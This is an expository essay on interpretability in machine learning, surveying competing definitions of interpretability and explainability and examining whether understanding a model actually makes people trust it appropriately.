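# Interpretability in Machine Learning: What It Means and Whether It Makes People Trust a Model

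## The claim that people trust a model they can understand

In machine learning, interpretability is an umbrella term for whatever makes a model or its outputs understandable to a person. Much of the research on it is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. People want interpretable models so they can find bugs, meet legal duties, or learn about the world from a model that predicts it well. Another reason, often given in research papers, company guidance and government policy, is that people will trust a model if they can understand it.

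The claim that people trust a model they can understand is an empirical claim with several parts, and both "understand" and "trust" have more than one meaning. It sounds like common sense, and it may be true of some models and some people.

### Models, accuracy and opacity

A model is a function that takes in data, such as a patient's symptoms, and returns data, such as the probability that the patient has flu. A machine learning model differs from other software because its parameters, the numbers that determine which output goes with which input, are not written by hand. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) follows statistical learning theory and defines a model as a function whose parameters come from training data. Typically, a training procedure works through examples with known answers and adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs are close to those answers. A model that sorts its inputs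 into categories is called a classifier.

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, which is the share it gets right of the examples they set aside before training. A high score on the training examples is weak evidence that the model is good, because it can do well on those by memorising them.

A good score on held-out data is the most obvious reason to trust a model, but it can be badly misleading. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% of the held-out posts right. When they looked at which words had driven a prediction, they found "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so it predicted the class very well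 in this collection but would be useless anywhere else. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same quirks, so no score on them could have exposed the problem.

A person can read all the parameters of a small model. A score that adds up five symptoms, each with its own weight, fits on an index card. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user can take in even a weighted sum when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction. The neural networks behind current language models have billions of parameters.

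Such models are hard to understand partly because of their size and partly because most of their parameters do not stand for anything a person has a name for. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the US defence research agency's programme on the subject, traces the difficulty to methods that build models of the world "in their own internal representations". A text classifier of this sort may first turn each word into a long list of numbers. Someone could print out every number in the model and still have no idea why it had put a given post in the atheism class. IBM's guidance page *What is explainable AI?* (2023, updated February 2026) tells customers that not even the engineers who create such a model can explain how it arrived at a specific result.

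An opaque model, or black box, is one whose workings a person cannot follow. Models are usually opaque because of their size and form, but a simple formula can also be opaque if a company keeps it secret.

### Who makes the claim

The European Union's expert group on AI wrote in its 2019 ethics guidelines that explicability is "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust in AI systems". India's government press office, PIB, has published a list of AI principles stating that "Understandability is fundamental to building trust" and that developers should design for it from the start. IBM defines explainable AI as processes and methods that allow people to "comprehend and trust the results" of machine learning. Shen, who disputes the claim, collected other examples, including Google's advice to developers and a *Nature Biomedical Engineering* editorial that called opening up algorithms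 to interpretation "a necessary first step" for trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which calls for a change of direction in the field, still treats users' trust as the primary objective of explanation.

These statements do not all make the same claim. According to the editorial, people cannot trust a model unless they understand it. That is too strong, because doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, as Shen observes. IBM claims only that explanations help. The US standards institute NIST, in a passage that Shen cites, says that explainability is needed to determine whether a system is trustworthy. That claim is about what an examiner can find out, not how users will feel.

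Some writers include trust in the definition of explainable AI. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, includes a definition in which the field explains decisions "in order to make these decisions trusted and easily understandable by humans". Trust is only an aim in that definition, but IBM's makes it a requirement. If explainable AI is whatever allows people to trust a model's results, then an explanation that left its readers suspicious would not count as explainable AI, and no test could disprove the claim that people trust a model they can understand.

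### From expert systems to DARPA

The claim is older than modern machine learning. In the 1970s researchers built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bloodstream infections. It was an expert system, meaning that its knowledge consisted of rules written by people, each pairing a situation with an action. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) open *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* with an early form of the claim, that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions. They wanted users to be able to ask how the program had made a decision, why it required a piece of information, or why it had not used another piece. To answer, the program needed a record of the rules it had applied, and it could then print those rules or an English equivalent as the explanation. Because those rules had produced the advice,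 there was little reason to doubt that the explanation was true of the program.

A few years later, Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, with a mean of 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave its advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

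The survey supports a weaker claim than that. The low score for infallibility means that the doctors did not demand perfection, and Teach and Shortliffe expected them to accept a program that performed as well as a human expert. The questionnaire recorded what doctors said they would want, but did not test whether they trusted a working system more with explanations than without. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they were not a cross section of the profession.

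Around 2000, researchers applied the idea to recommender systems, which suggest films or music to customers. They found that people liked recommendations better, and felt more confident about them, when they thought they could see the reasons. The stakes were low, since a bad recommendation would only waste an evening.

By then, learned models were replacing systems built on hand-written rules. According to DARPA's call for proposals, the early systems could leave a trace of their inference steps, but they were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world, while the models that replaced them were more effective and more opaque. Because these models had no hand-written rules to print, explaining one required a separate procedure, which can get the model wrong.

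Two 2016 publications gave the claim its present form. The first, "Why Should I Trust You?" by Ribeiro and colleagues, presented LIME, a method that explains a single prediction of an opaque model by fitting a simple model around it. They argue that people will not use a model or a prediction they do not trust, and they distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is deployed. Explanations, they argue, help people trust and use machine learning effectively, provided the explanations are "faithful and intelligible". In their newsgroup example, however, the explanation rightly reduced people's trust in the model.

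In August of the same year, DARPA asked for techniques that would enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One of its example users was an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, when some are false alarms. The word "appropriately" is important because this analyst doesn't need more trust in the algorithm. An analyst who trusted every recommendation would pursue all the false alarms too.

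On its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA called explainable AI essential if "future warfighters" were to understand and appropriately trust their machine partners. IBM's guidance for business customers repeats this sentence, including the reference to warfighters, but its opening definition omits the word "appropriately".

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton asked what papers meant by trust when they called interpretability a prerequisite for it. Six years later, in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (2022), Reinhardt found the word no clearer. From here on, trust means an attitude, the view that one can rely on the model when something is at stake. Reliance is what a person does with the model's output, whether they accept, change or ignore it. Trustworthiness is the model's actual fitness for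 a given task. Any of these can occur without the others. A nurse may distrust a triage model but follow it because the hospital requires it. A doctor may trust a model but ignore it today because a laboratory result has just come in, and both may trust a model that is worthless. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review funded by DARPA, researchers generally measure trust by asking people to reflect on their own attitudes, whereas use of a system is a sign of reliance.

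Trust can also be warranted or unwarranted. It is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that people would trust the model less if it were less trustworthy. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) therefore gives explanations two tasks, to increase trust in trustworthy systems and distrust in untrustworthy ones. Both tasks are relative to a contract, a stated thing the user counts on the system to do. A flu model might deserve a doctor's trust for adults in winter but not for infants.

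### The links in the claim

"Interpretability makes people trust a model" compresses a chain of steps, and a step can fail while its neighbours hold. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor reads the list and decides whether to accept the prediction. For the doctor's trust to rise, and for the rise to be a good thing, all of the following must be true:

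1. The model has some property that deserves the name interpretable. People use the word for different properties, and the flu model may have one of them and lack the rest.
2. An explanation conveys that property to the doctor. A list of three symptoms might; a table of four thousand weights would not.
3. The explanation is true of the model. If the model had in fact gone by the patient's ID number, the list of symptoms would be false, however sensible it looked.
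4. The doctor understands the explanation, well enough, for instance, to foresee what the model will do with the next patient.
5. The doctor's trust rises as a result.
6. The model deserves that trust.

Ribeiro and colleagues cite a real data set in which patient ID correlated heavily with the outcome in both the training and validation data, so a model could score well by using it. If a true explanation lists the ID number as the most important feature and the doctor understands why that is a problem, the explanation has worked, and the doctor should trust the model less. A false explanation of the same model that shows only the symptoms may well raise the doctor's trust, and a hospital that only asked its doctors how much they trusted the model would count that explanation a success.

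Testing one end of the claim therefore cannot establish all of it. Users may like an explanation that misdescribes the model, or fail to understand one that describes it accurately. DARPA's evaluation framework, as presented in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, is also a chain. Explanations should give users a better mental model of the system (a working picture of how it behaves) and improve their performance with it, and these should in turn produce appropriate trust. Each of these steps is a hypothesis. The following sections cover the links in the claim in order, starting with the meanings of "interpretable", then the methods of explanation, the checks on whether explanations are true, what people understand, how far they trust the model, and whether they are right to trust it.

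## What people mean when they call a model interpretable

The claim that interpretability makes people trust a model assumes, first, that the model has some property that can properly be called interpretability. Lipton reviewed the machine learning literature to identify this property and concluded that there was no single one. Many authors called their models interpretable without defining the term, and those who defined it meant different things. Lipton sorted what they wrote into reasons for wanting an interpretable model and properties that might make a model interpretable. Researchers still use these categories.

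### Five reasons for wanting an interpretable model

The reasons Lipton found all arise because training minimises one measure of error, while the people who use the model also care about things that nobody has managed to write into that measure. A company that screens job applicants wants productive employees, but it also wants to hire ethically and legally, which it cannot directly train a model to do. People ask for an interpretation when they cannot learn enough from predictions and scores about whether a model meets such aims.

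Trust is the first of the five, and Lipton found several meanings for it. If trust is only confidence that the model will be accurate, a high enough accuracy score should produce it, and interpretability adds nothing. Trust might also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, even if the understanding serves no purpose. Or it might mean being willing to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Handing over control does little harm if the model errs only where people err too, but someone should keep watching a model that fails on cases people find easy.

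Some researchers want to use models to learn about causes. A simple regression might show a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, and scientists could then test whether the drug causes the defects. The regression alone cannot establish this, because an unobserved factor may cause both.

Others want to know whether the model will still work when conditions change, which Lipton calls transferability. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction matched the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, patients with asthma would get less of it and the pattern would no longer hold. Credit scores have a similar weakness, since a borrower can improve one by requesting a higher credit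 limit without becoming more likely to repay.

The fourth reason is to get more information than the output alone provides. A student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper learns little if the adviser only names a conference. A diagnostic model that also shows similar past cases gives a doctor useful information beyond the diagnosis, even if the doctor learns nothing about how the model works.

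The last is fairness. Courts use models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and an accuracy score gives little assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race. Lipton adds that people should be able to contest such decisions. To do so, they need an explanation whose claims someone could show to be false, and a way to change the decision if those claims are false.

One property is unlikely to serve all five. Similar cases may help a doctor with a diagnosis but give a defendant nothing to dispute.

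### Transparency: how the model itself works

Lipton divides the properties into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it after training. Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to the way it was trained.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton argues that human capacity is so limited that the vagueness covers only a few orders of magnitude. Whether a model is simulatable can also depend on whether we consider the whole model or a single output. For example, a decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions where each answer determines the next question, until the last one determines the output. A tree that is 20 questions deep can have more than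 a million end points, which nobody could survey, but reaching any one output takes only 20 questions. The tree is therefore simulatable if we judge it by the work behind a single output, but not if we judge it by its total size.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A question in a decision tree might be whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and a weight in a linear model (one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results) might represent how strongly a symptom counts as evidence. A model that uses anonymous or heavily processed features isn't decomposable, because its inputs have no intuitive explanation. Lipton warns that even readable weights can mislead. The association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and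 weak immunity, so someone who read the weight alone could wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could give such a guarantee for neural networks. With this guarantee, a person knows something about how the model will behave when its owner retrains it automatically, but not why a given patient got a given score.

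Lipton uses these distinctions to dispute the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. To work out one output of a linear model with 500 features by hand, a person has to do 500 multiplications and add up the results. A small neural network with three inputs, four internal units and one output has 21 parameters and needs only 16 multiplications, plus a simple operation at each unit. The network is easier to follow by the standard of simulatability. Lipton says unwieldy rule lists and deep trees can also be less transparent than a compact network.

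A linear model is still more algorithmically transparent than a neural network, but it can also be less decomposable. Neural networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, such as a series of temperature readings. To predict as well, a linear model often needs features that an engineer has built from those readings, and these can be hard to describe. Lipton and two co-authors found that, on medical records, linear models came close to a neural network's performance only with such features.

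Whether a model is interpretable depends on its size and inputs as well as its type, though large neural networks are still hard to read. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares models that people usually call interpretable and applies Lipton's three categories to them. It limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Some of its other models give each feature its own curve and add up the values. These take too much calculation to simulate, but they are still decomposable because a reader can look at each curve separately.

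Post hoc explanations can take the form of text, pictures, similar examples, or a description of what the model depends on near one input. Adding them to an opaque model doesn't make it less accurate. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this post hoc sense. Nobody can step through the calculations in a colleague's brain, and the colleague may make a decision through one process and explain it later through a quite separate one. Admissions officers have cited "leadership" for choices that had more to do with race. A model trained to produce explanations that people like could mislead them in the same way.

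### What the person has to understand

Other definitions depend on whether a person can understand the model. The broadest is in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which calls a model interpretable if someone can explain it, or present it "in understandable terms to a human". Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted this definition from a dictionary. A printed tree, a chart or a sentence could meet it, if the person understands it. They leave open what counts as understanding, and they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. They want researchers to settle the matter by experiment, using tests that range from studies of experts doing their real work to formal proxies that involve no people.

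They are more exact about when anyone needs an explanation. They argue that the need arises when the problem is incompletely stated, which is different from having an uncertain answer. An engineer can put a margin of error on a missile's estimated position and reason with it. A bank cannot list beforehand every way a loan model might be unfair, and no margin of error covers what the list leaves out, so somebody has to look at the reasons for the model's decisions. On this view, aircraft collision avoidance systems need no explanation, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and the systems have proved reliable in use.

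The same presentation can be interpretable to one user but not to another. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a doctor making a bedside decision needs something they can understand quickly, whereas a scientist may be willing to spend hours on an explanation. A person's expertise also matters. Anyone who calls a model interpretable in this sense therefore has to say to whom and for what task.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) uses a narrower definition, taken from a survey Biran and Cotton published the same year. It defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats "explainability" as a synonym. By this definition, a loan model is interpretable to a rejected applicant to the degree that the applicant can understand why it rejected them.

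Miller's review draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to examine what people accept as a cause. People rarely want the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of many, and they usually have a contrast in mind. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it, and "your income was below the level we require" may be enough. A statistical answer, such as "80% of similar applicants default", satisfies people less unless it comes with a causal explanation.

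Someone can understand the cause of a decision without being able to work the decision out. The applicant who knows that income was the obstacle still cannot calculate the model's output for a neighbour. Conversely, a clerk who notices that the model refuses everyone from a certain district could predict its refusals correctly without knowing whether it uses the address or some other feature the residents share.

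### Whether the explanation is true, and what it explains

An observer can also be confident of understanding a cause and be wrong. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), by Murdoch and colleagues, addresses this by setting three requirements for choosing an interpretation method. The first is predictive accuracy. If the model predicts poorly, the relationships it has learned may not exist in the world, and studying them has little point. The second is descriptive accuracy, the degree to which the method "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine learning models". The third is relevance, which means the result must give a particular audience some insight into the problem it cares about.

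If the flu model based its predictions on patient ID numbers, a list of symptoms would seem relevant to a doctor but would have no descriptive accuracy. A full printout of the parameters would describe the model accurately, but a doctor would not find it relevant.

Murdoch and colleagues describe two ways to improve descriptive accuracy. One is to use a simpler model from the start, which Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. People can describe a simpler model's structure accurately, but the model may predict less well on complex data. The other is to analyse a model after training, which does not change its predictions. If someone has to choose between descriptive and predictive accuracy, the choice depends on what the audience needs.

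*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) separates explanation from interpretation and argues that neural networks are already explainable. On one standard philosophical account, to explain an event is to deduce it from a law and the facts of the case. A network's output can be deduced in this way, with the function it computes as the law and the input as the facts. The deduction may take billions of steps, but it is still an explanation, even if the length makes it harder to understand.

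Erasmus and colleagues describe interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. Suppose an explanation of a breast scan's classification mentions a variable *v*. A radiologist who doesn't know what *v* means can't understand the explanation. If someone checks how the system was set up and replaces *v* with "radiologically white tissue", the radiologist has a new explanation of the same classification in familiar terms.

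An interpretation can also cover fewer cases than the original explanation. A network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number follows one rule for positive inputs and another for negative ones. Someone who only needs the positive cases can replace the function with "the output equals the input", which is exactly right for those inputs. Other interpretations only approximate the original.

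Erasmus and colleagues argue that more accurate models are harder to understand, rather than less explainable as people often say. But their account sets a low bar for "interpretable", because nearly any explanation can be made a little easier for somebody to understand. It also allows approximations, and a reader who gets a simple one may not be able to tell how much it leaves out. Anyone who wants to rely on the model would also need descriptive accuracy.

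### A formal definition

None of these definitions gives a procedure for deciding whether a given model is interpretable to a given user. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues try to supply one in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026). In mathematics, a symmetry is a change that leaves some property the same. They propose four symmetries and call a model interpretable for a given user if it satisfies all of them.

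The first, inference equivariance, is a strict version of the idea that a user can predict the model's output. There are two routes from an input to an answer in the user's own words. On one, the model computes its output and a fixed dictionary translates the output for the user. On the other, the dictionary translates the input and the user works out the answer. The model passes if both routes lead to the same answer for every possible input. The example is a model that receives two numbers about a picture of a digit, which is either a zero or a one:

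| Digit in the picture | X₁ ("is a one") | X₂ ("is black") | Output Y ("is even") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model uses only numbers, which the dictionary translates into the words in quotation marks. For a zero that is not black, the model takes in (0, 0) and returns 1, which translates as "even". The user is told that the digit is not a one and not black, concludes that it must be a zero, and knows that zero is even. The two routes give the same answer here and on the other two rows. The table has no row for a one that is black, so a model that returned "even" for that case would pass on all three rows and still fail the definition.

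A complete check therefore needs a row for every possible input, and the number of rows grows exponentially with the size of the input. A picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. At a billion checks a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. (The number of checks is far smaller than the usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, although Barbiero and colleagues write that it is larger. Their claim would be true of a picture of 17 by 17 pixels.) Checking a sample is feasible but guarantees nothing about the other inputs.

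The second symmetry, information invariance, is meant to make the check manageable. The model must first condense its input into a much smaller summary that keeps everything relevant to the output. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, which means that once the summary Z is known, the full input X adds no information about the output Y. If ten yes-or-no facts were enough to summarise the picture, the table would shrink to 1,024 rows. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, does not qualify because it works on the original inputs and does not guarantee that such a summary exists.

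The third condition, concept-closure invariance, concerns the dictionary that translates the model's parts into the user's concepts. A translation is sound if both words refer to the same objects. "Black" can be translated into French as "noir", but not as "un" ("one"), because some black objects are not ones. If a model's parts match none of the user's concepts, it has no sound translation. A decision tree that splits on individual pixels therefore fails this condition, even though a decision tree is a standard example of a readable model. A concept bottleneck model satisfies it by design, because it converts its input into concepts chosen by people before it computes an output.

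The fourth is structural invariance, which requires the model to have a form that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model that returns a high probability when exactly one of two inputs is present. A student who thinks only in weighted sums cannot reproduce it, because if each input raises the total on its own, both together must raise it further. A researcher who can add a correction for the case where both are present can reproduce it exactly, so the model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student. A concept bottleneck model fails this requirement if an unrestricted neural network computes the output from the concepts.

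Barbiero and colleagues answer several objections. Kevin Murphy says in his 2023 textbook that there will never be a universal mathematical definition, because what counts as interpretable depends on the user and the task. They reply that three of their four symmetries already refer to the user. Another objection is that nobody has formalised some properties people associate with interpretability, such as simplicity, so it is too early to say whether four symmetries are enough. Barbiero and colleagues reply that one can add more.

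That reply is reasonable, but it makes the list provisional, and the list has changed. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), by much of the same group, proposed only the two-route condition as the definition. It held that any function is interpretable in principle, given the right dictionary and the right user, and that a model is partly interpretable if the routes agree on some inputs. By June 2026 the group had three symmetries instead of four. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) derive these from the needs of a "bounded formal user", someone with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to compute. The model must agree with this user on what each concept means, its output must not change unless a concept does, and it must combine the concepts in ways the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement, however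 clear each condition is. They add that different premises would lead to a different theory of interpretability, as different postulates lead to different geometries. This concedes much of Murphy's point, because they offer a method for writing definitions, with a separate definition for each kind of user.

Another difficulty is that someone has to describe the user before the test can be run, stating which concepts the doctor has and which kinds of formula the doctor can reason about. Real doctors have no ready-made description of this kind, and a mistake in writing one would carry over into the test's result.

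### Interpretable or explainable

Much recent work distinguishes interpretability from explainability, but papers define the distinction differently. In a review for physicists, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its scientific content. Newton's law of gravity, for example, would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, since its form would be the same. It is explainable because physicists can connect its terms with what they know about masses and distances. Gambhir and colleagues hold that, in general, no model is explainable without being interpretable, because one has to identify some part of a model before relating it to anything.

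*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), which presents a system for rating the credibility of news sites, similarly defines interpretability as how well a human can understand a model's internal mechanics. But it defines explainability quite differently, as the ability to give a reason for a specific output after the fact. It acknowledges that its own system may not be fully interpretable at the level of parameters, and points to the justifications the system produces for each decision. By these definitions, the system is explainable without being fully interpretable, which is common. The disagreement with the physicists is mostly about words, but a reader who applied one source's definition to a sentence from the other would get a false statement.

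Definitions also differ on whether an interpretable model must relate to real-world concepts. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, requires a meaningful connection to them and states that a simple formula does not guarantee one. Gambhir and colleagues would count that connection under explainability. A short equation whose terms correspond to nothing physical would therefore be interpretable under their definition but not under the survey's.

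Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some authors hold that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but not every interpretable model is explainable. A third group uses the words interchangeably. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct an account and communicate it. For example, an analyst at a bank might successfully interpret the loan model and then write a letter to the applicant, who has to interpret the letter and may still not understand it.

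Even narrower terms such as simulatability have changed meaning. Lipton used it for a property of the model alone. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it for the degree to which explanations help a person, or another language model, predict a model's outputs. A large neural network can never be simulatable in Lipton's sense, but it could be highly simulatable in the newer sense if it came with a helpful explanation.

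### Three models, four verdicts

The definitions are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same models. Suppose a hospital has three. The first is a decision tree with several hundred thousand end points, each reached through at most 20 questions about named symptoms and test results. The second is a linear model that adds up 500 named features, each with its own weight. The third is a neural network that classifies scans and comes with a saliency map, which marks the pixels where a small change would alter the output most.

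For the saliency map, Lipton adds the caution that it holds only for the exact image in question, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. By Miller's definition the verdict on the network would depend on the doctor. A bright patch on the map shows where the network's output is sensitive, and a doctor who sees a tumour there may feel that the cause is clear. The map does not say whether the network responded to the tumour's shape, its brightness or a mark that the scanner left in the same place. The other definitions give firmer answers:

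| Definition | Deep decision tree | 500-feature linear model | Neural network with saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton): a person can work through the calculation in reasonable time | Yes for one patient (20 questions); no for the whole tree | No: 500 multiplications for each patient | No |
| Decomposability (Lipton): every part has an intuitive meaning | Yes: each question is in plain words | Yes, though a weight can change sign when someone adds or removes a feature | No: most parameters stand for nothing a doctor could name |
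| Interpretation of an explanation (Erasmus and colleagues): someone can turn the explanation into one that is easier to understand | Yes: the path for one patient | Yes: a list of the largest contributions | Yes, if the doctor finds the map easier to understand than the calculation |
| All four symmetries (Barbiero and colleagues) | No, unless the user can reason about a tree of this size | No: nothing condenses the 500 features into a few concepts | No: the map works on raw pixels, and the network has no form the user can reason about |

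## What follows from having no agreed definition

When a hospital calls its 20-question decision tree interpretable, the tree may meet one definition of the word but not another, and the hospital's doctors cannot tell which one it means. Researchers disagree about what to do. Some doubt that anyone needs the word, some would keep it as long as people say which property they mean each time they use it, and some want a single definition precise enough to test.

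### Whether anyone needs the word

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) challenges the common view that machine learning has a "black box problem", partly because the meaning of interpretability is unclear. People usually define an interpretable algorithm as one they can understand, but it is no clearer what it means to understand an algorithm. They might want to understand the prediction, the process that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. If the concept is this unsettled, nobody can say whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, correctly formalizes it.

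The process and the justification are especially easy to confuse. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes "how their neurons are firing". The description could be true and still give no reason to accept the answer. Similarly, a full record of a loan model's calculations would show an applicant how the software reached a refusal, but not whether the refusal was reasonable.

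Krishnan also argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve those goals. For example, a bank worried about discrimination can compare its model's refusal rates for men and women with similar finances without having to interpret the model. If the bank describes its problem as a lack of interpretability, it has mistaken one possible solution for the problem. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

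This advice works best when people can say beforehand what they are worried about. The bank has to think of sex as a possible ground of discrimination before it can compare the rates. With the newsgroup classifier, a test on posts from another source would have shown that something was wrong, but not that the word "Posting" was the cause. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they cannot state a problem completely, and their argument applies to such cases.

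In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They say that understanding a model may be valuable in itself, and that even if it is only a means, it may be useful for almost any purpose, as money is. But money is useful because every shop accepts the same kind. Understanding is less interchangeable, since Lipton's doctor and defendant need different kinds.

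### One word, several properties

Beisbart and Räz do not expect to find one meaning behind all the uses of "interpretable", but they don't think this makes interpretability subjective. People ask different questions about a model and weigh accuracy and simplicity differently. Once someone specifies an aspect of interpretability, however, whether a method has addressed it is a matter of fact. For example, although a doctor's task determines whether the doctor needs a simulatable model, the doctor's preferences don't affect whether a given decision tree is simulatable.

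*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) takes what it calls a "strongly pluralist stance". Two rival explanations of the same output can both be worth having, for instance if one shows what caused it and the other relates it to similar cases with different causes. The paper concedes that benchmarks for explanation methods often cannot serve as objective standards, because the concepts vary with the goal and the type of model.

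Having several definitions of interpretability works only if people say which one they mean, and often they don't. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined any goal of explanation. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate.

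A pluralist also doesn't need a formal definition, because a plain sentence can name a property well enough. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves ask authors to state what they are explaining and to whom, but don't insist on mathematics. Their checklist for papers includes "helps trust" as an example of a claim that is too vague.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners from industry and academia, most of whom thought common definitions were important. Ten took "interpretability" to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output.

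### Whether the field can tell that it is improving

Barbiero and colleagues think that naming a property is not enough. In 2025 they called research on interpretable models "ill-posed", partly because the field had not formalised a definition. Their 2026 paper on the Standard Interpretable Model shows the gap by writing down the problem that someone who trains an interpretable model is trying to solve:

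minimise L(f(z; θ), y) over θ, such that f is "interpretable" for h

Here f is the model, θ its parameters, z the input, y the correct answer, L the error, and h the person who has to understand the model. A computer can work on the first half, but the second half is a word in quotation marks, and no training procedure can enforce it until someone replaces it with a condition. Developers can substitute something measurable, such as a limit on a tree's depth, but the substitute captures only part of what people mean by the word.

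One objection is that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory coming later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning could always be measured, because anyone could see that predictions were improving. They find no such clear signal in research on explanations.

Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners illustrates the difficulty. The respondents had used 40 methods. In explaining how they chose one, 18 cited ease of implementation or good documentation, and only 10 cited rigorous research behind the method. Twenty had wanted to increase trust, and 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet 26 said the methods had helped at least moderately. Those 26 may be right, but Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that in earlier research practitioners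 were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

Precise criteria would help, but explanations that contradict each other can still meet them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a neural network carries out internally. Under its strict criteria, an explanation has to predict the network's behaviour and match the causes at work inside it. Many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour met these criteria. Some proposed different algorithms, and others located the algorithm in different parts of the network. This result does not refute Barbiero and colleagues' conditions, which apply to models rather than to explanations of this kind.

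Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the standard to individual claims instead of the word "interpretability", arguing in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability methods must produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. "This tree is interpretable" would fail because no observation could refute it. Replacing it with "A nurse can work out the tree's output for one patient within five minutes" would meet the standard, since timing a few nurses could show the claim to be false. A separate measure for each purpose would give the field the measure of progress that Barbiero and colleagues rightly say it needs, and pluralists can accept that.

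### Judging the research by the decisions it enables

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by what people can do with it. It calls research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions outside interpretability research, such as retraining the model or overriding one of its outputs. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without those insights.

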